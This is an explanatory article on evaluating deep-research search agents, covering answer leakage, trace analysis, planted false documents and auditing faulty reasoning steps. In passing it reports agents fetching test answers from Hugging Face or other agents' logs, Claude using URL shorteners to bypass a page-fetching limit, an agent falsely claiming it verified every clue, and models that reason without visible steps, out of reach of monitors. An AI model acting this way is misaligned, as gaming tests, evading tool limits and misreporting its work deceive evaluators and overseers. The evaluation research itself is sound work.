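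*Fresh questions*, like those in LiveBrowseComp, have no leaked answers at first, but every evaluation creates new material that can leak. This is another reason to replace the questions regularly. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers.

Publishing traces lets outsiders find leaks, though it doesn't prevent them. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team read agents' logs and found that many agents had looked up a test's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need log checks however well they design a test, because they can't anticipate every exploit.

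Publishing an agent's trace can also leak a test's answers. Pang and colleagues found agents retrieving other agents' traces, old evaluation logs and papers that printed the answers to example questions. Han and colleagues warned of this danger, yet released their own complete logs so that others could audit them. For proprietary agents, they suggest publishing summaries of the traces. A summary reveals less of the test, but an auditor has to trust the developer's account of what the agent retrieved.

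## What do recorded searches and page visits reveal about success and failure?

Tool-use traces can help explain why an ordinary run succeeded or failed, in addition to helping auditors catch leaks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used traces to examine whether agents give wrong answers because they never find the right pages or because they misuse the pages they find, and whether agents that search more give better answers.

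### Six agents under the same conditions

Liu and colleagues ran six open-weight models on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, giving each the same tools, retriever and documents. GPT-4o judged the final answers. People had already labelled the evidence and gold documents, so a program, rather than a judge model, could check which of them each search returned.

| Agent | Accuracy | Gold documents retrieved | Median searches | Median context (tokens) | Unfinished runs |
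|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86,000 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84,000 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66,000 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72,000 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68,000 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52,000 | 9.8% |

GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy and the fewest searches, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy and the most searches.

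### Counting the evidence in a trace

Liu and colleagues divide each run into *episodes*. An episode is one search plus any page visits before the next search. *Cumulative evidence recall* is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent has retrieved so far, averaged over all questions:

recall after K episodes = (1/N) × Σ |C| / |E|

N is the number of questions, E is the set of evidence documents for a question, and C is the subset of E that the agent retrieved in its first K episodes. If a run ends before episode K, its final value counts.

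The shipyard question has five evidence documents: the pages about the band, Olsen, the *Solveig*, the bridge and Brandt. Suppose an agent makes six searches.

| Episode | Subject of the search | Evidence returned | New documents | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ships' cooks who played in bands | None | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Brass bands in hill towns | Band | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | Olsen's years at sea | Band, Olsen | 1 | 40% |
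| 4 | The ferry *Solveig* | *Solveig* | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | Repairs to the *Solveig* | *Solveig* | 0 | 60% |
| 6 | Bridges lost in floods | None | 0 | 60% |

The agent then picks one of the other three yards on the *Solveig* page and gets the question wrong. Its recall is 60% after six episodes, and this run would also contribute 60% to the average at K = 25.

Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes in the real runs added no new evidence. Roughly half of the evidence that agents found in their first 25 episodes came from the first five, and by then GLM 5.1 had retrieved a gold document on 51.9% of the questions. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but most of the extra searches found nothing new.

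Liu and colleagues call the episodes after the agent finds its last new evidence a "wasted tail". Some of those searches may still have been useful, because the labels cover only pages that support the reference answer. If the agent looked up the other three yards to rule them out, it would probably retrieve no new evidence documents, and the measure would count those searches as waste.

The same problem affects their estimate of how much accuracy agents would lose under a search limit. They calculate that stopping every run after 20 episodes would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. This is an upper bound, because it assumes an agent that had retrieved a gold document by then would have given the same answer without searching further.

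### Accuracy, evidence and effort

Across the six agents, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with cumulative evidence recall after 25 episodes (r = 0.99), but only weakly with the average amount of context an agent used (r = 0.16).

The correlation with recall stayed at 0.96 or above when Liu and colleagues resampled the questions and when they left out one agent at a time, so it doesn't depend on a few questions or a single agent. But six agents are a very small sample, and a different set could give a weaker correlation.

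Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between context use and accuracy from each agent's mean context use. The medians in the table above give a different correlation, about −0.8, but with either average, agents that used more context weren't more accurate.

Searching more may still help a given agent. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on the same questions at different levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised the average number of searches from 1.9 to 23.9, evidence recall from 17% to 49%, and accuracy from 13% to 35%. The higher setting also makes the model reason for longer, so the extra searches may not explain all of the improvement.

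*AutoSearch* (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B to make a fixed number of searches per question. One search was nearly enough for simple factual questions, but on a set of multi-hop questions, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. The agents in Liu and colleagues' comparison averaged at least 20 searches per question, so the comparison can't show much about agents that search too little.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

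Liu and colleagues classify every failed run as either a *retrieval gap*, in which the agent retrieved no gold document, or a *utilization gap*, in which it retrieved at least one. Run C in the museum example is a utilization gap because the agent found the museum's history page but took the wrong year from it.

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five of the agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. These figures include unfinished runs. When Liu and colleagues counted only runs that gave an answer, the share fell to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6 and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. So when either of these agents gave a wrong answer, it had usually retrieved a gold document.

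An agent with many retrieval gaps needs better queries or a better search engine. In 55% to 67% of each agent's retrieval gaps, the agent had found no evidence document at all, not even one with an intermediate clue. More searching may not help with utilization gaps if the agent already has the evidence it needs.

But an agent can have a utilization gap without having enough evidence. In the shipyard run above, the *Solveig* page lists Harsund among four yards. Chen and colleagues' annotators identified gold documents by whether they contained the final answer, which this page does, so the run counts as a utilization gap. But the agent never found the page about Brandt's apprenticeship, so it had no good reason to choose Harsund. Liu and colleagues describe gold documents as sufficient to derive the answer, which isn't true of the *Solveig* page.

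They partly address this by separating runs that retrieved all the gold documents from runs that retrieved only some. For Kimi K2.6, 71.4% of utilization gaps occurred in runs that retrieved all the gold documents, which is stronger evidence that the model misused them. For gpt-oss-120b, 43.2% occurred in runs that missed some of them.

*DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) tested the use of evidence separately by placing gold evidence directly in the model's context, along with varying amounts of distracting text. Accuracy fell as the distracting text increased, even though the evidence was always there. The paper expresses the chance of a correct answer as a product:

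P(correct) = P(R) × P(U | R)

Here R means the agent retrieves the gold evidence, and U means it uses that evidence correctly. The formula leaves out correct answers given without any gold evidence, but it allows a rough comparison of the best and worst agents. GLM 5.1 retrieved at least one gold document on 86.0% of the questions, and gpt-oss-120b did so on 59.6%. Dividing their accuracies by these figures gives a P(U | R) of about 86% for GLM 5.1 and 64% for gpt-oss-120b.

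If gpt-oss-120b found gold documents as often as GLM 5.1 but used them no better than it does now, its accuracy would rise from 38% to about 55%. If it used them as well as GLM 5.1 but found no more of them, its accuracy would rise to about 51%. Liu and colleagues conclude that strong agents succeed by writing queries that retrieve evidence, but by this estimate, gpt-oss-120b has almost as much to gain from using evidence better as from finding more of it. The estimate assumes that the additional questions would be no harder than those for which it already finds gold documents. It also counts runs that are missing some gold documents as failures to use evidence.

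Liu and colleagues attribute some of the errors to formatting. They compared each wrong answer with the reference answer character by character, and counted moderately similar pairs as format errors and very similar pairs as "subtle" errors. Together these made up 19.9% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues suggest that cleaning up the format would recover about that share. This is probably too optimistic, because the method can count a factual error as a format error. Run C's wrong year would fall within the range for format errors, since "1971" and "1974" share three of their four characters, a similarity of 0.75.

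### Different agents on the same question

Questions whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to reason about, so low recall may not be the cause of wrong answers. To hold difficulty constant, Liu and colleagues looked at the 366 questions on which some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

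When agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. The extra searches are probably a result of failing to find the evidence rather than a cause of wrong answers, since an agent can stop once it finds what it needs.

The 2.2% is the success rate of runs that retrieved no gold document. Liu and colleagues don't report what share of correct answers came from such runs, but their other figures put an upper limit on it. Correct runs retrieved about 92% of the gold documents on average, so at most about 8% of them can have retrieved none. The limit is much lower for GLM 5.1, which found no gold document on 14.0% of the questions. Retrieval gaps account for at least 13.4 of those 14 points, so it answered at most 0.6% of the questions correctly without a gold document, which is less than 1% of its correct answers.

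An agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and retrieve the gold document that way, much as run B did with the museum, so retrieving the document doesn't show that the agent hardly used its memory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate skill at writing queries from queries that draw on prior knowledge. High recall may therefore sometimes result from already knowing the answer, and tracing where the queries came from might help to show when it does.

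Experiments that change how much evidence a model gets show cause and effect better than records of its searches and page visits. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a better retriever, its recall and accuracy both rose. This supports the view that finding more evidence helps on average, but doesn't show that it would fix a particular run. Even when Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the evidence documents, it answered only 87.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 did better in Chen and colleagues' version of the experiment, which suggests that some of GPT-4o's failures were due to the model.

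### How searches go wrong

Liu and colleagues also used traces to study how agents change their queries, comparing the words in each query with those in the one before. gpt-oss-120b repeated a query almost word for word in 5.0% of cases, while the other agents did so in at most 1.5%. Agents that often made broad changes of direction could still be accurate. Kimi K2.6 made such changes most often, in 70% of cases, and had the second-highest accuracy.

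Changing direction can help when an agent has misread a clue. One question described a state by its population growth, the year its governor married and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state was Idaho, and the answer was its state bird, the Mountain Bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It chose Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to fit, and answered with the Himalayan Monal. Kimi K2.6 checked a series of American states against the clues and found the right one. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

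Zhou and colleagues also found this kind of failure to be common in the trajectories they analysed. An agent often had several plausible directions early on but followed one before gathering enough evidence to compare them, and its later searches tended to reinforce that choice. Committing early isn't always a mistake, though. GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, compared with 68 the other way round.

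Some failures come from the software. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, 11.3% of Tongyi DeepResearch's search calls were malformed, mainly because it sent a list of queries to a search tool that accepted only one. Those searches never reached the retriever, but an evaluator who saw only the agent's 52.2% accuracy might have blamed its search strategy. Traces can also reveal conduct that an answer's score can't show. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool.

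### A check on the open web

To see whether the results depended on the fixed collection, Liu and colleagues ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with live web search. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, 64.0%, and made the fewest calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the most, 81 per question, and scored 61.5%.

The open web has no relevance labels, so a judge model assessed whether the facts an agent had gathered were enough to answer the question. Across the four agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions with enough facts and at 0.12 with the number of calls. This agrees with the main result but is weaker evidence, because there were only four agents and the judge may be more likely to rate the facts as sufficient when a run reaches a convincing answer.

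Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of errors on the open web, where the term was defined differently than on BrowseComp-Plus. An open-web error counted as a retrieval gap if the agent never gathered sufficient evidence, even if it had found a page containing the answer. The failed shipyard run would therefore count as a retrieval gap on the open web but as a utilization gap on BrowseComp-Plus. Because the definitions differ, these percentages don't necessarily mean that finding evidence was a bigger problem on the open web.

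### What the labels and traces miss

Relevance labels are incomplete even in a fixed collection, because Chen and colleagues' annotators didn't check every document against every question. When annotators checked samples of one another's labels, they agreed a little over 80% of the time on average. If an agent finds a valid page that has no label, its measured recall will be too low, and a wrong answer may count as a retrieval gap instead of a utilization gap.

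Larger collections make complete labelling harder. Liu and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus because they knew of no other public test of this kind with the labels they needed, but *CORE* (2026) uses two newer tests. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 232 questions and about 6 million articles. The other pairs 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million web documents and has 6,695 question–document relevance judgments, or about 117 per question. BrowseComp-Plus has about six evidence documents per question.

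Agents also don't necessarily read the documents they retrieve. The documents averaged about 5,200 words, so a 512-token snippet usually showed less than a tenth of the document, and the answer was sometimes further down. If an agent retrieved a gold document but never saw the answer, its failure could still be recorded as a utilization gap.

Labels for individual passages would help, but *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) points out that the BrowseComp-Plus labels apply only to whole documents. Even passage labels would show only what text reached the model, not that the model had used it.

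Analyses like this one also need full traces, which commercial developers often don't release. Liu and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly so that others could reproduce the runs.

Tool calls are a more dependable record of a trajectory than written reasoning, because the software can log every query and page visit, whereas a model may reach a conclusion without writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish between monitors that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

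One sign of this is that models can solve harder problems without visible steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

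A search agent's guess may therefore not appear in the trajectory. An agent could settle on Harsund before its first search, then look up the band, the ferry and the bridge without mentioning the yard. Deng and colleagues' answer-before-evidence measure depends on the model's visible text, so this run would score 0, the same as a run in which the agent found Harsund on the web.

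## How do agents respond when the evidence is deliberately changed?

Recorded runs can show that agents usually answer correctly when they have retrieved the right page, but not that the page led to the correct answer, since the agent may already have known it. An evaluator can test this by changing what the agent retrieves, running it again and comparing the answers. The LiveBrowseComp team did this by removing the supporting documents. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), patterns across recorded runs only make a cause plausible, while a controlled rerun tests it directly.

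The agent has to be free to react to the change. Suppose an evaluator alters the page about the hill town's brass band so that it names the founder as Hansen instead of Olsen. The agent might search for Hansen and end up with the wrong shipyard, or it might find no ship's cook called Hansen, search again and recover. Editing the name in the record of an earlier run wouldn't show which of these would happen, because the later searches in that record would still be about Olsen.

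Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, inserted faults such as empty or outdated search results at a known step in runs by Claude Haiku 4.5, then let the agent continue. It still answered correctly after 82% to 84% of the faults. For the runs that failed, a judge model was given the searches, their results and the reference answer, and was asked to name the step where the agent first went wrong. It picked the correct step in 26% of cases when the fault was in the first step, 25% when it was in the second and 43% when it was in the third. The samples are small (43 runs at most), but they suggest that an evaluator with only a recording of the run would often blame the wrong step. An agent can also fail a rerun by chance, so such experiments need reruns with nothing changed, which Pothuru and colleagues had not yet done.

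### When the search results are false

*DeepStress* replaces the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which writes one document of about 100 words for each query. The team sets the probability that a document is accurate, that it is relevant, and that its source looks trustworthy. Gemma bases accurate documents on the labelled evidence for the question and is told to introduce severe factual errors into false ones.

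The team ran 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. Six of the systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort each, and the other six were set-ups of open search models with three to eight billion parameters. Each system answered every question in seven settings, one with all three probabilities at 100% and six with one of them lowered to 50% or 0%, for a total of 33,600 runs.

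When every document was false, the systems still answered 33.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly on average, compared with 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. Memory explains most of this difference. Without a search tool, the models answered between 18.5% and 68.5% of the HotpotQA questions and at most 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 65.5% on HotpotQA without searching and 60% with only false documents. A right answer could therefore mean that the agent judged its sources well or that it ignored them. The near-zero result on BrowseComp-Plus may not hold for larger models, which answered about a quarter of those questions from memory in the LiveBrowseComp experiments.

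The table combines both question sets and gives the share of right answers, then the share of wrong ones. In the remaining runs, the agent withheld an answer or never produced one.

| System | All documents accurate | Half accurate | None accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81.0% / 12.0% | 68.2% / 17.5% | 30.5% / 32.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% / 3.8% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 24.2% / 8.2% |
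| Search-R1 | 80.2% / 19.5% | 51.0% / 49.0% | 10.5% / 89.5% |

Search-R1 looked as good as GPT-5-mini at medium effort when the documents were accurate, but when they were false, Search-R1 gave a wrong answer nine times out of ten and never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini at high effort rarely gave a wrong answer, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 searches.

In the middle setting, each document has an even chance of being accurate. Accurate documents agree because they draw on the same evidence, while the team did nothing to make the false ones agree. An agent can therefore compare several documents and look for the claim that recurs. If n searches all concern the same fact, the chance of getting at least two accurate documents is

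1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ

This is 25% for two searches and 81% for five, so an agent that stops early has little to compare.

False documents misled agents more than irrelevant ones did. DR-Tulu, an open research model, gave wrong answers in 59.1% of runs when every document was false and 33.8% when every document was irrelevant. Distrusting a source could also lower accuracy. When the documents were accurate but read like clickbait from a junk website, Search-R1's accuracy hardly changed, while GPT-5-mini's at high effort fell from 63.2% to 33.0%.

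### One false summary among true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a set of 100 tasks in which the false information is a single document. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made its three deliveries that month on schedule. The answer is Brindle Components, but no record states that it did both. An agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and shipping times, or use payment accounts and gate logs instead.

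In the clean condition, the agent searches these records along with the BrowseComp-Plus documents. In the noisy condition, the team adds a short trade-magazine review that names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, as meeting both requirements. The agent can still find the records that refute the review.

*Conditional deference* measures how often the planted document changes a right answer into the planted one:

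conditional deference = (tasks right when clean and answered with the planted claim when noisy) / (tasks right when clean)

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

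MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the clean tasks, but MiMo accepted the planted claim more often. Qwen3-32B's score fell by only seven points because it had answered few of the clean tasks correctly.

The team ran further experiments with GPT-5.4 to find the cause. Every noisy run retrieved the false document and at least one true record, but the agent averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete route on 16 tasks instead of 45. When the team put all the records and the false document directly into the context, GPT-5.4 got 91 tasks right, compared with 12 when it had to search. With only nine wrong answers, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the planted answer when searching, so it could usually reject the false claim once it had the evidence.

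A general instruction to verify the answer raised the number of right answers from 12 to 28. A warning not to trust summaries that conflict with the records raised it to 67, but that warning more or less describes the trap.

Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In another task, about April deliveries, GPT-5.4 twice retrieved a record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The agent still answered that Rook had delivered everything on time.

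### How a perfect clean score can hide unreliability

*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of an agent that never fails a clean task but often gives the planted answer. Suppose it takes m stages of searching to disprove the false claim. Once the agent has seen the claim, it has a probability s of stopping before each stage and repeating the claim. It gets through all the stages with probability (1 − s)ᵐ, so

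P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 0.2 and m = 3, the agent stops before the first stage 20% of the time, before the second 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and before the third 12.8% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), for a total of 48.8%. It still gets every clean task right, because it stops early only when there is a false claim to accept.

The formula assumes that every search completes one stage and that the agent always answers correctly after disproving the claim. It also assumes a limit of at least m + 1 searches, one for the first lookup and one for each stage. A higher limit wouldn't help, since the agent has already chosen to stop. If only half of the searches completed a stage, the agent would have more chances to stop. Its chance of completing each stage would be 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or two-thirds, and it would give the false answer 70% of the time even with no limit.

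Nobody has measured s or m for a real agent, so 48.8% isn't a forecast. The model proves only that an agent can have a perfect clean score and still make frequent errors when sources conflict. The Rook case also violates one of the model's assumptions, because GPT-5.4 already had the evidence against the claim.

### Finding a page, opening it and using it

In both these experiments, the search tool returned text from the documents, so agents didn't have to open anything. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* instead gave agents a tool that lists five results with short previews and lets them choose which pages to open. The false claim was a wrong answer that the model itself had given without searching, which the team then placed in the conversation as an earlier guess.

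The first experiment tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, two open models with 35 and 30 billion parameters, on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, for 6,000 runs in all. A wrong hint raised the share of answers that matched it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. A correct hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron, so both agents still failed in most runs with the right answer already in the conversation.

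The team then intervened at successive stages, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Without help, the gold page appeared in the search results in 31% to 44% of runs, depending on the model and the hint. When the team put it at the top of the first list of results, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the gold page there raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. Putting the decisive passage straight into the context raised accuracy over unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.

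Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. After 20 rounds, the software removed the tools and prompted it for a final answer. In 19 of the 51 runs that had the decisive passage from the start, Nemotron used all 20 rounds and then returned nothing. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct.

To test belief separately, the team turned off search and gave four models passages containing the answers to 709 questions. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% with no hint to 57.2% when the conversation already contained a confident wrong answer, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on that answer. An insistent user also lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, from 94.9% to 82.4%, but it declined to answer more often than it gave the user's wrong answer.

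Liu and Zhu's retrieval and utilization gaps sort failures by whether the agent retrieved a gold document. The three experiments make finer distinctions:

| Possible failure | *DeepStress* | *DRNOISE* | *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not finding evidence | Not tested | Compares the records retrieved with and without the false document | Puts the gold page first |
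| Not opening it | Can't occur | Can't occur | Records which listed pages the agent opens |
| Believing a false claim | Makes documents false | Adds one false document | Adds the model's own wrong answer |
| Not using evidence | Mixes true and false documents | Supplies all the records at once | Supplies the decisive passage |

A developer could use such results to decide what to fix. For example, a better search engine wouldn't have helped Nemotron in the 19 runs that returned nothing.

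Scoring errors can mislead an evaluator even in a controlled experiment. In a side test, a small model gave 400 answers without a wrong hint and 400 with one. All 800 were right, but the scoring program accepted 154 of the answers given without the hint and none of those given with it. The program rejected any answer followed by a source marker, and the hint changed how often the model added one, so the hint appeared to reduce accuracy.

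### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Some of the false documents in *DeepStress* are absurd, such as one that describes Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. An agent that rejects this might still accept a date that is wrong by two years. False claims on the real web also often agree with one another because they spread by copying, so an agent that looks for the claim that recurs could reach the wrong answer. In a check of 50 documents from *DeepStress*, annotators judged supposedly accurate ones to be inaccurate in 13 of 69 ratings.

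The false documents in *DRNOISE* are more plausible, but the test puts the agent at another disadvantage because the false answer is stated outright, while the agent has to piece together the true one. Replacing one of the true routes with a report that stated the right answer raised GPT-5.4's noisy score from 12 to 63. Conditional deference also varied with presentation. It was 84% for the trade-magazine review and 83% for an official audit report, but 54% for a hesitant post on an anonymous forum.

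Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether people could cope with this kind of trap in *Synthetic Web*. They invented a small web of 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%. The human sample was small, but the result suggests that the task was fair. Unlike GPT-5.4 in the supplier tasks, GPT-5 made about as many searches as before, so less searching doesn't explain its drop in accuracy.

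Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result too much, but they didn't test lower positions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted false documents for agents that write reports and found that rank had little influence, while the source's authority and style mattered more.

None of these experiments measures how often agents encounter such documents in ordinary use. If one question in fifty led to a page like the supplier review, an agent that accepted the claim 80% of the time would lose at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, too little to distinguish from sampling error on most tests. Average accuracy matters less if someone plants a page, because they can choose which question it targets.

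## How often does a right answer rest on faulty steps, and can an auditor find them?

Even without planted documents, agents make errors, and some of the runs containing them still end in the right answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, published in June 2026, measures how often this happens and tests whether a language model can find the faulty steps afterwards.

The team gave 465 questions from GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted every question in two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, which supply the tools and manage the run. This produced 2,790 trajectories.

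### What counts as an error

The team divided each trajectory into *spans*, which are stretches with one local aim, such as finding candidates or checking a date. A search and its rewordings usually belong to the same span.

Experts labelled a span as a *process error* if it introduced, used, reinforced or finalized a bad judgment that affected the route to the answer. A judgment was bad if it was mistaken, lacked support, contradicted the evidence or came too early. Failed searches, tentative guesses, tool faults and mistakes that the agent later corrected didn't count as errors by themselves.

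These exclusions matter because research involves much trial and error. An agent that looks up the wrong brass band and finds nothing has only lost time, but it makes a process error if it settles on that band and bases later searches on it.

Two language models from different families first proposed error spans, with instructions to miss as few as possible. Two human experts then read each trajectory, accepted or rejected the proposals, added errors the models had missed, and settled disagreements. Seven experts shared this work, each spending more than 300 hours.

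### Errors behind right answers

The experts found at least one process error in 1,890 trajectories (67.7%). Errors appeared in 97.3% of trajectories with a wrong answer and 36.9% of those with a right one.

The first of these two figures is unsurprising, since an agent that gives a wrong answer has nearly always committed to a mistaken judgment somewhere, if only in its last span. The second is more informative. Together, the percentages imply that about half of all runs ended in a right answer, that roughly 500 of those contained an error, and that about 96% of the runs without an error ended in a right answer. An error-free run is therefore strong evidence that the answer is right, but the reverse inference is much weaker.

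The right answers in those 500 runs weren't all lucky, since most of the runs had only one error span and the agent may have had good evidence for everything else. In one such run, the question asked for the title of an essay on a 19th-century war. One clue was that the essay's author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A helper agent reported that the historian Alexis Peri fitted this clue, but the trajectory contained no searches by the helper, and several of the talks it listed weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and said in its final answer that it had verified every clue. The run got full marks because the title was correct.

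Studies of other kinds of agents have found comparable rates, although each defines a faulty run differently. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested agents that operate websites through the screen. The best one, from Google, completed 83.2% of its tasks, but about two-fifths of those successes had answers that weren't fully grounded in what the agent had seen. In one task, an agent recommended a course from memory without leaving the site's landing page. *BABA-Bench* (2026) had agents act on behalf of patients. In 254 (28%) of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, the agents broke a procedural rule, for example by acting without consent.

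Better models may not solve the problem. *DataTrace* (2026) tested seven models on finding the root cause of faults in data. Between 15% and 23% of each model's right answers were ungrounded, and the rate wasn't clearly lower for better models. GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate, but because it gave the most right answers, about 10% of all its runs ended in a right but ungrounded answer. The figure was 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was right much less often.

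*SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 100 search runs in which a good search path led to a wrong answer or a poor one led to a right answer. Some agents reached right answers through many near-duplicate queries, which is inefficient but not necessarily faulty, since such queries can still produce evidence. A smaller group relied on prior knowledge.

### Which steps are most dangerous

The team that later built the TELBench test from these trajectories also labelled each span with one of eight stages, including planning, retrieval, source verification and computation. Retrieval was the most common stage, but only 2.9% of retrieval spans were errors. Errors made up 60.5% of decision-making spans, where the agent compares candidates and picks one, and 51.8% of finalization spans, where it writes the answer.

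*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* concludes that many failures come from how agents commit to information rather than from searching. This result is partly due to how errors were labeled. An error span has to affect the answer through a bad judgment, and failed searches don't count, so a poor query that misses the crucial page usually isn't labeled an error. The 2.9% error rate for retrieval is therefore compatible with Liu and Zhu's finding that many failed runs never retrieved a gold document. The error rate for finalization is also hard to interpret, because about half of the runs ended in a wrong answer, and the final span would normally state that answer.

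The experts' labels also distinguish 18 types of fault. The most common is an evidence gap, in which the agent makes a claim without adequate support. But runs with evidence gaps were less likely to fail than runs with several rarer faults:

- The agent never checks one of the question's conditions.
- It misreads a condition.
- It searches among the wrong set of candidates.
- It holds on to an early candidate despite contrary evidence.

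This makes sense because an unsupported claim may still be true, while an agent that misreads a condition searches for the wrong thing. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which studied open-ended research tasks, also traces failures to false claims that spread through a run and to agents that stick to early claims.

### How DRIFT audits a run

One way to audit a trajectory is to give all of it to a language model and ask which spans contain errors. The TELBench team proposes a more structured method, DRIFT, which tracks the agent's claims through the run. The auditing model sees the question and the spans, but not the reference answer or the experts' labels.

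Here is an invented five-span run on the shipyard question. The agent must find the yard that repaired a certain ferry and trained the designer of a bridge destroyed by a flood.

| Span | What the agent does | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads about two unsuitable brass bands, then finds one that a ship's cook called Olsen founded | No error |
| 2 | Wonders whether Olsen sailed on the *Marta*, then finds a page that names Olsen as cook on the *Solveig* | No error |
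| 3 | Reads that four yards repaired the *Solveig* and decides that the answer is Harsund because it was the largest | Error |
| 4 | Finds that Harsund trained apprentices and treats this as proof that it trained the bridge's designer | Error |
| 5 | Answers "Harsund" and states that it has confirmed both conditions | Error |

The answer is right, so the outcome label is 1. DRIFT audits the run in three main steps.

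To build the **claim ledger**, a model reads the whole trajectory and lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each one, it records where the agent introduced the claim, where the claim first affected the work, which later spans used it, and how firmly the agent held it.

**The support check.** The model then looks for evidence in the trajectory for each claim that affected the work. It rates the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. The result for this run would look something like this:

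| Claim | Introduced in | Used later in | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen sailed on the *Marta* | Span 2 | Nowhere | Exploratory | Not checked |
| Olsen was the *Solveig*'s cook | Span 2 | Span 3 | Consequential | Direct |
| Harsund is the yard | Span 3 | Spans 4 and 5 | Finalized | Missing |
| Harsund trained the bridge's designer | Span 4 | Span 5 | Finalized | Weak |

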